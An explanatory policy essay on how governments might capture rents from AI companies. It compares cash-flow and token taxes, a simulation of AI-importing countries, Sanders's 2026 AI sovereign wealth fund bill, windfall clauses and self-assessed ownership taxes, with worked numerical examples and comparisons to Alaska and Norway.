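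### Norway's oil tax

Norway charges oil and gas companies its ordinary 22 percent company tax plus a special tax, which together take 78 percent of each extra dollar of profit. Since 2022, the special tax has been a cash-flow tax. Companies deduct their investments immediately, and the state pays out the value of the deduction when they have too little income to use it. A company with other Norwegian oil profits that spends $100 million on a dry well saves about $78 million in tax. Companies keep drilling at a tax rate that would otherwise drive them away, because the state bears most of the cost of failures.

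The same tax would be much harder to apply to AI companies. An oil company has to drill for Norwegian oil in Norwegian waters, under a licence from the state. An AI company can train its model almost anywhere that has chips and power, and can transfer legal ownership of the finished model without moving anyone. Oil has a market price, so the state can tell when a company sells it too cheaply to its own subsidiary, but an unreleased frontier model has no identical copies on sale whose price the state could use for comparison.

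Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a model in a country with a 50 percent cash-flow tax, and the government refunds $5 billion. Before anyone knows how good the model is, the company sells it for $1 billion to a subsidiary in a country with no tax, and pays $500 million in tax on the sale. The model turns out to be worth $60 billion, but the government has lost $4.5 billion.

One way around this is to tax sales where the customers are. Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a cash-flow tax of this kind in 2016 and dropped it in 2017. It would have taxed companies' sales to Americans, minus their American costs, and exempted exports. Moving a model's legal owner to another country wouldn't have changed the tax, because the customers wouldn't have moved. However, a laboratory that developed its models in the United States and made most of its sales abroad could have received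 refunds indefinitely, and foreign governments would have had to tax its foreign sales themselves.

### A country that imports its AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tests different taxes for a country like Britain, whose AI comes from foreign companies. In the simulation, robots work inside the country, so their income is easy to tax. The AI owner charges well above cost and takes the difference, about 13 percent of the country's output, as a licence fee paid to its parent company abroad. Because businesses can deduct the fee, ordinary company tax collects almost nothing from it. The foreign owner uses the money to buy up the country's capital.

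| Tax | Revenue as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

Requiring the computers to be inside the country makes almost no difference in the long run, because by then the profit comes from the model rather than the machines. The paper concludes that compute and token taxes would largely miss the rent. But the token tax Irwin and colleagues propose is a percentage of the price customers pay in their own country, so apart from its exemption for businesses, it is much closer to the levy on AI revenue.

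The simulation holds the rent at a fixed share of the value that AI helps to produce, so the owner can't raise its prices in response to the levy, and the levy falls on the rent almost by construction. In a competitive market, customers would pay much of the levy. The foreign owner can also spend its money only on the country's assets. When the paper lets it buy goods instead, foreigners don't necessarily end up owning so much of the country.

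If residents own the AI companies, as in the United States, the rent stays in the country and the problem becomes inequality. A tax on residents' wealth can then capture the rent, which it can't do when the owners are foreign.

### What politicians have proposed

Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the most detailed federal token tax proposal, which he and two other Democrats introduced in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sold or their revenue from AI products, whichever was higher, so they couldn't avoid the tax by redefining tokens. A business that ran an open-weight model itself to cut its workforce costs would also pay. The money would fund jobs in areas like housing and child care, and the tax rate would rise with unemployment.

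That last feature would raise more money when more people needed work, but it has little to do with rent, because unemployment can also rise in an ordinary recession, when AI companies are earning less.

Senator Mark Kelly has introduced legislation for an AI Horizon Fund, to be paid for by new technology taxes, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a fee on the electricity that large data centres use. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, has suggested a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has floated a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models.

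Some politicians are in no hurry to tax AI, partly because many AI companies don't yet make a profit. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* quotes an analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center who thinks strong AI profits, or a widespread AI-related shortage of entry-level jobs, could push Congress to act.

### The case against a special tax

Many economists think governments should improve the taxes they already have. Gordon and Patel make this case in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. The usual aims of an AI tax are to slow AI down and to raise money, and they point out that these conflict, because a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. They accept that a tax on a true windfall would do no harm, but expect it to be hard to collect and perhaps years away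 from raising much.

They also think the sums would be too small. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of national income to 175 percent by 2056. Gordon and Patel cite work by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which growth from AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the rich, although the government taxes those gains lightly. If it taxed them at ordinary income rates, debt would end up lower than it is today.

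Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, published by the Tax Foundation, prefers a broad tax on consumption, which reaches rent without anyone having to identify it. If the government adds 25 percent to the price of everything, someone with $1 million of rent can buy $800,000 worth of goods and pays $200,000 in tax, the same as under a 20 percent tax on the rent. New investment bears no extra burden, because investors pay only when they spend what they earn. But billionaires spend very little of their wealth, so the government might wait decades for the money. People on low incomes spend most of what they earn, so they bear the tax straight away unless the government gives some of the revenue back.

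*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) focuses on a similar delay in the income tax. Investors owe tax on a gain only when they sell, and if they die first, nobody ever pays it. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would tax billionaires' gains on publicly traded shares every year. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so the bill would cover any billionaires among its founders and early investors, whose gains include whatever rent stock market investors expect the company to earn.

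## Public ownership stakes and wealth funds

Companies would have to pay most of these taxes in cash, which AI companies that are still losing money may not have. They do have valuable shares, so Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would collect its 50 percent tax in stock. Sanders took the idea from law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz but chose the rate himself. Bearer-Friend explains in GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* that he and Polcz never specified one.

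### How the bill would work

Under the bill, any company with more than $200 million a year of revenue from AI would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, leaving its existing owners with half of the company. If founders hold special shares with extra votes, the Treasury would get an equal number of those too. Normally a company's board or shareholders have to approve new shares, but the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, points out that the bill would override them. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent.

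AI revenue would include income from data centres, AI chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them off, and the Treasury would take half of the AI business only. *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (Axios, 2026) questions whether large technology companies can separate their businesses this way. Google, for example, would have to separate Gemini from a search engine that already depends on it.

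A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

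With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority. It could usually pass its own proposals too, because many small shareholders never vote.

Each year, Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value on direct payments to Americans or on programs such as health care, education and housing. Congress would decide the split, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a payment.

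Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 as Senate bill 4825. In mid-August it had no cosponsors and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. However, Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans agreed that AI companies should transfer half their stock to a public fund.

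### Seven trillion dollars or one

Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project estimated more than $1 trillion, but he counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and a separated Gemini business. The bill also covers chips, data centres and robots, and Axios lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies it would reach. If Nvidia is worth $5 trillion, half of it would add $2.5 trillion. Sanders's press release doesn't break down the $7 trillion, but the difference in scope probably explains most of the gap.

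A 5 percent annual payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 per American. From a $1 trillion fund, it would be $50 billion, or about $150 each. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, so even the larger payout would equal only about 3 percent of their earnings.

Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But every share receives the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

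In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) notes that AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares and its stake would shrink. If it sold 5 percent of its remaining shares each year, a 50 percent stake would fall to 25 percent in about 14 years. The bill provides only that no payout may require a sale, though Roll Call reports that the fund couldn't sell shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales and suggest that the government could also borrow against the shares.

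### Smaller and voluntary stakes

OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed public funds. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes OpenAI's plan for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and Anthropic's for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". The quoted phrases don't specify whether the funds would buy their shares or get them for free.

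Sam Altman has since suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to an American fund, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Moon (2026). Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. At that value, 5 percent of the company would be worth about $257 per American, and a 5 percent annual payout from that would be about $13. Sanders told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Newsday (2026), that people who make such offers hope to "buy off the public".

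The Trump administration has preferred to negotiate with companies one at a time. Schena counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. Any income goes to the government without a specified use. In February 2025, Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund, but no formal fund exists, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. In June 2026, Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support taking stakes in AI companies too.

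Bearer-Friend and Polcz think voluntary deals invite corruption, because a company could give the government shares in return for lighter regulation. The shares might also carry no votes, and a later administration could undo the deal without anyone else's approval.

A company can also promise in advance to share any enormous profit, an arrangement called a windfall clause. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed the idea and gave an illustrative schedule. A company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profit between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of profit above 10 percent. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that earned $141 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic's share price implies, would owe $210 million. The 20 percent rate would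 apply only to yearly profit above $1.2 trillion.

Because a company adopts a windfall clause before the profits arrive, investors can account for it when deciding what to pay for shares. But it is hard to make the promise last. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns worked much like a windfall clause, and the company dropped it when it wanted to raise more money.

### Free shares and bought shares

Suppose a company cost $20 billion to build, including a normal return for its investors, and is now worth $100 billion. The other $80 billion is rent. The table shows what the government gains from a half share, depending on what it pays.

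| What the government pays for half | Gain if the company stays at $100 billion | Gain if it falls to $10 billion | Gain if it rises to $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 billion | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Half the original cost, $10 billion | $40 billion | −$5 billion | $90 billion |
| The market price, $50 billion | $0 | −$45 billion | $50 billion |

Suppose a government buys half of a company that cost investors $20 billion to build. If it pays half the original cost, the purchase has the same effect as a 50 percent cash-flow tax, and the government gets half of the rent. If it gets the shares for free, it also takes $10 billion that investors needed to recover their costs. If it pays the market price, it captures none of the rent, because the sellers already receive it in the price. A fund that buys shares can spread later gains more widely, but it profits only if the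 company does well enough after the purchase.

Sanders answers worries about a crash by pointing out that the shares would be free. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he told reporters (Munis 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). The public can't lose money it never paid, but it could lose income that Congress had come to rely on.

The economist Dean Baker thinks AI is probably a bubble and that a fund would end up giving more public money to billionaires. That risk is serious if the government buys shares, but much smaller under Sanders's bill, which also forbids using the fund to rescue AI companies. Baker would rather have companies in every industry give the government shares in place of the corporate income tax. Avi-Yonah explains that the corporate tax already makes the government a silent partner in every company, sharing in both profits and losses.

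### The fear of a second levy

Korinek and Lockwood find that a surprise tax on existing capital does less damage than taxing the normal return every year, but they consider it impractical because investors would fear expropriation. After the next wave of investment, the government would have the same reason to take a half share again.

Suppose investors put $10 billion into a new model and expect it to be worth $16.1 billion in five years, a normal return of 10 percent a year. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that the government will take half the shares in a second levy before then, they expect only $14.5 billion, or 7.7 percent a year. They will invest only if they expect the model to be worth at least $17.9 billion without the levy, so some worthwhile projects won't go ahead even if the second levy never comes.

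Sanders describes his levy as a one-time tax, but the bill would also tax every later share issue. Whenever a company sold new shares or paid employees in shares, it would have to give the fund the same number of shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the levy and sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that will be worth $15 billion. The company is then worth $115 billion. The fund owns half, or $57.5 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion. The other private shareholders are left with $47.5 billion, down from $50 billion, although the project created $5 billion of value. They bear the whole cost of the data centre but get only half its value, so they gain only from projects worth more than twice their cost.

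If the company built the same data centre with its own cash, the fund would bear half the cost and both sides would gain $2.5 billion. The rule therefore favours companies like Nvidia, which have large profits to reinvest, over laboratories that depend on selling shares.

Founders of new companies could also anticipate the levy. Suppose a start-up is worth 20 times its revenue. Its owners' shares would be worth $4 billion just before revenue reached $200 million and $2 billion just after, and wouldn't be worth $4 billion again until revenue reached $400 million. Some owners would sell the company or hold back its growth to avoid that loss.

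### Rents the fund would miss

Shares entitle their owners to the normal return as well as to rent. The levy would halve the value of everyone's shares, including those of recent buyers who had paid for the expected rent. Axios also points out that the levy would dilute pension funds and workplace retirement accounts, so some of the money would come from the Americans the levy is supposed to help.

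A stake in the laboratories also captures nothing if the rent goes to someone else. The Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* warns that suppliers or the businesses that adopt AI could end up with it. In the $40 example, the owner of the scarce chips gets the whole $40, so a half stake in the company that makes the product captures no rent. Sanders's bill handles this better than Altman's plan because it covers American chip designers and data centres. It would have trouble reaching TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands, and it doesn't cover a law firm that uses AI to halve its costs.

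Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention a broader tax, although for a different purpose. They write that the government could raise $1 trillion if every company on the American stock exchanges gave up 2 percent of its shares. That is about what Bruenig estimated for a half stake in three AI companies, and the broader tax would include the companies that adopt AI. It would also take shares from companies that earn no rent.

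Korinek and Lockwood value public shareholdings as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, taxes on wages will bring in less, but shares in AI companies will probably be worth more. The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers while competition kept the companies' profits low. Users would then get most of the gains, and the fund would have little to pay the people who lost their jobs.

### Letting a company price its own model

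Most of these proposals require someone to work out what a company is worth or how much rent it earns. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl described a way to avoid this in *Radical Markets* (2018). Under their system, which supporters call partial common ownership, the owner of an asset announces a price for it, pays a yearly tax on that price, and has to sell to anyone who offers that much.

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to the laboratory that owns it, and the annual tax is 5 percent of the value the laboratory announces. If it announces the true value, it pays $500 million a year. If it announces $4 billion, it pays $200 million, but a competitor can force it to sell at that price. The laboratory has no reason to misstate the value if the chance that someone would buy at $10 billion in a given year is also 5 percent. Raising the price by a dollar then costs 5 cents in tax and brings in an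 extra dollar one time in twenty. If buyers are rarer than that, the laboratory does better by announcing less than the true value.

A tax on an owner's announced price, at which anyone may buy the asset, works better for land than for AI models. A laboratory that sold its model could keep a secret copy, or quickly train a similar one with the same staff and methods. Models lose value so fast that the announced price would need constant revision. A hostile government could also buy the model. The tax falls on the model's full value, including the part that recovers training costs, rather than on rent alone.

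### The government as owner and regulator

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that public ownership would tempt the government to loosen regulations, overlook the exploitation of workers and users, and suppress competition. The $40 example shows how it could come to suppress competition. When two sellers compete the price down to $60, users gain $40 a unit and a fund that owns half of each seller gets no rent. If both charged $100, the fund would collect $20 a unit and users would lose that $40. The public is better off with competition, but a government that sends out yearly cheques gets more obvious credit for the $20 than for the lower price. The bill tells the commission to promote fair competition and forbids it to coordinate rival companies, though the commission might still be slow to welcome new competitors.

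Prospect suggests that this conflict of interest could explain Altman's offer, since 5 percent of the company might be a small concession for protection from strict rules.

Bruenig replies that critics of state ownership contradict each other, since some expect the state to chase profits and others expect it to overregulate companies. He thinks the outcome depends on what the officials in charge want, and cites the Norwegian oil company Equinor, which earns large profits, and the U.S. Postal Service, which the government runs for other reasons. This is a good answer to the claim that the conflict always ends the same way. But officials change with elections, so a fund might have both problems at different times.

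Baker asks why progressives would want to give Trump more power over companies. Bruenig answers that presidents don't need shares for that. Trump pressured the broadcaster CBS, which the government doesn't own, and forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model for a time. Bruenig says Trump's most significant use of the government's new stakes has been to stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois. The steel example is weak evidence about AI, because a president gains little politically from controlling a steel mill, while directors at a chatbot company could influence what millions of people read about an election.

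The commission's independence is supposed to prevent this, but the majority leader and the Speaker often belong to the same party, which could then choose every candidate. The other three members don't have to come from the opposition, even though no more than four can come from one party.

Avi-Yonah thinks control is the main reason to want a stake, and would prefer a "golden share", which lets the government veto certain company decisions, like the one it holds in U.S. Steel. A government doesn't need half of a company if it wants only control, which a golden share can give, or only revenue, which non-voting stock gives. Avi-Yonah also warns that if AI did serious harm, voters might blame a government that was supposed to control it.

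### Moving abroad and going to court

An AI company couldn't escape the levy just by moving its legal address abroad. It would usually still count as American under the bill if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. These rules wouldn't stop researchers from leaving Anthropic to start a company in London that sells to Americans over the internet.

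Opponents would also challenge the levy in court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, to show that a government can collect taxes in something other than cash. But the Constitution requires Congress, unlike a state, to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning land, among the states by population, unless it is a tax on income. Sanders's bill labels the levy an excise tax on AI activity, which would avoid this rule, but opponents could argue that a tax measured by a company's stock is really a tax on property.

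They could also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts rarely apply it to taxes, but a tax that transfers half the votes in a company is unusual. The commission might also have trouble in court, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president.

### Alaska and Norway

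Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since 1976 and has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund is now worth $91 billion, according to Schena. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and it is $1,200 for 2026.

In recent years, the state has withdrawn about 5 percent of the fund's value annually, the same rate as in Sanders's bill. That is about $4.6 billion a year from a $91 billion fund. Paying $1,200 to roughly 630,000 people takes about $760 million of it, and most of the rest supports the state budget. Congress could make the same choice with an AI fund, so the $1,030 per person is closer to a maximum than a forecast.

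In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states. They found that the dividend had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, and that part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Payments of the size Sanders predicts would therefore probably not cause many people to leave work, though the study doesn't cover an economy where AI has already taken the jobs.

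Norway's fund holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. It invests oil money in small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, so a collapse in the oil price wouldn't ruin the fund. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, and if their shares lost half their value, the yearly payout would also fall by half.

Bruenig notes that the closer Norwegian comparison is with the companies the state partly owns, such as Equinor, where it has a 67 percent stake. Prospect treats Norway as a warning because the country still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic while it invests in sustainability. But the fund is probably not the main reason Norway still licenses these projects, since its 78 percent tax on oil profits and its share of Equinor would give it a reason to keep drilling even if it had never saved any of the money.

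Private investors own a third of Equinor, so a majority stake for the state doesn't necessarily drive them away. But the state founded the company and began selling shares in 2001, so investors knew the state controlled it when they decided what to pay.
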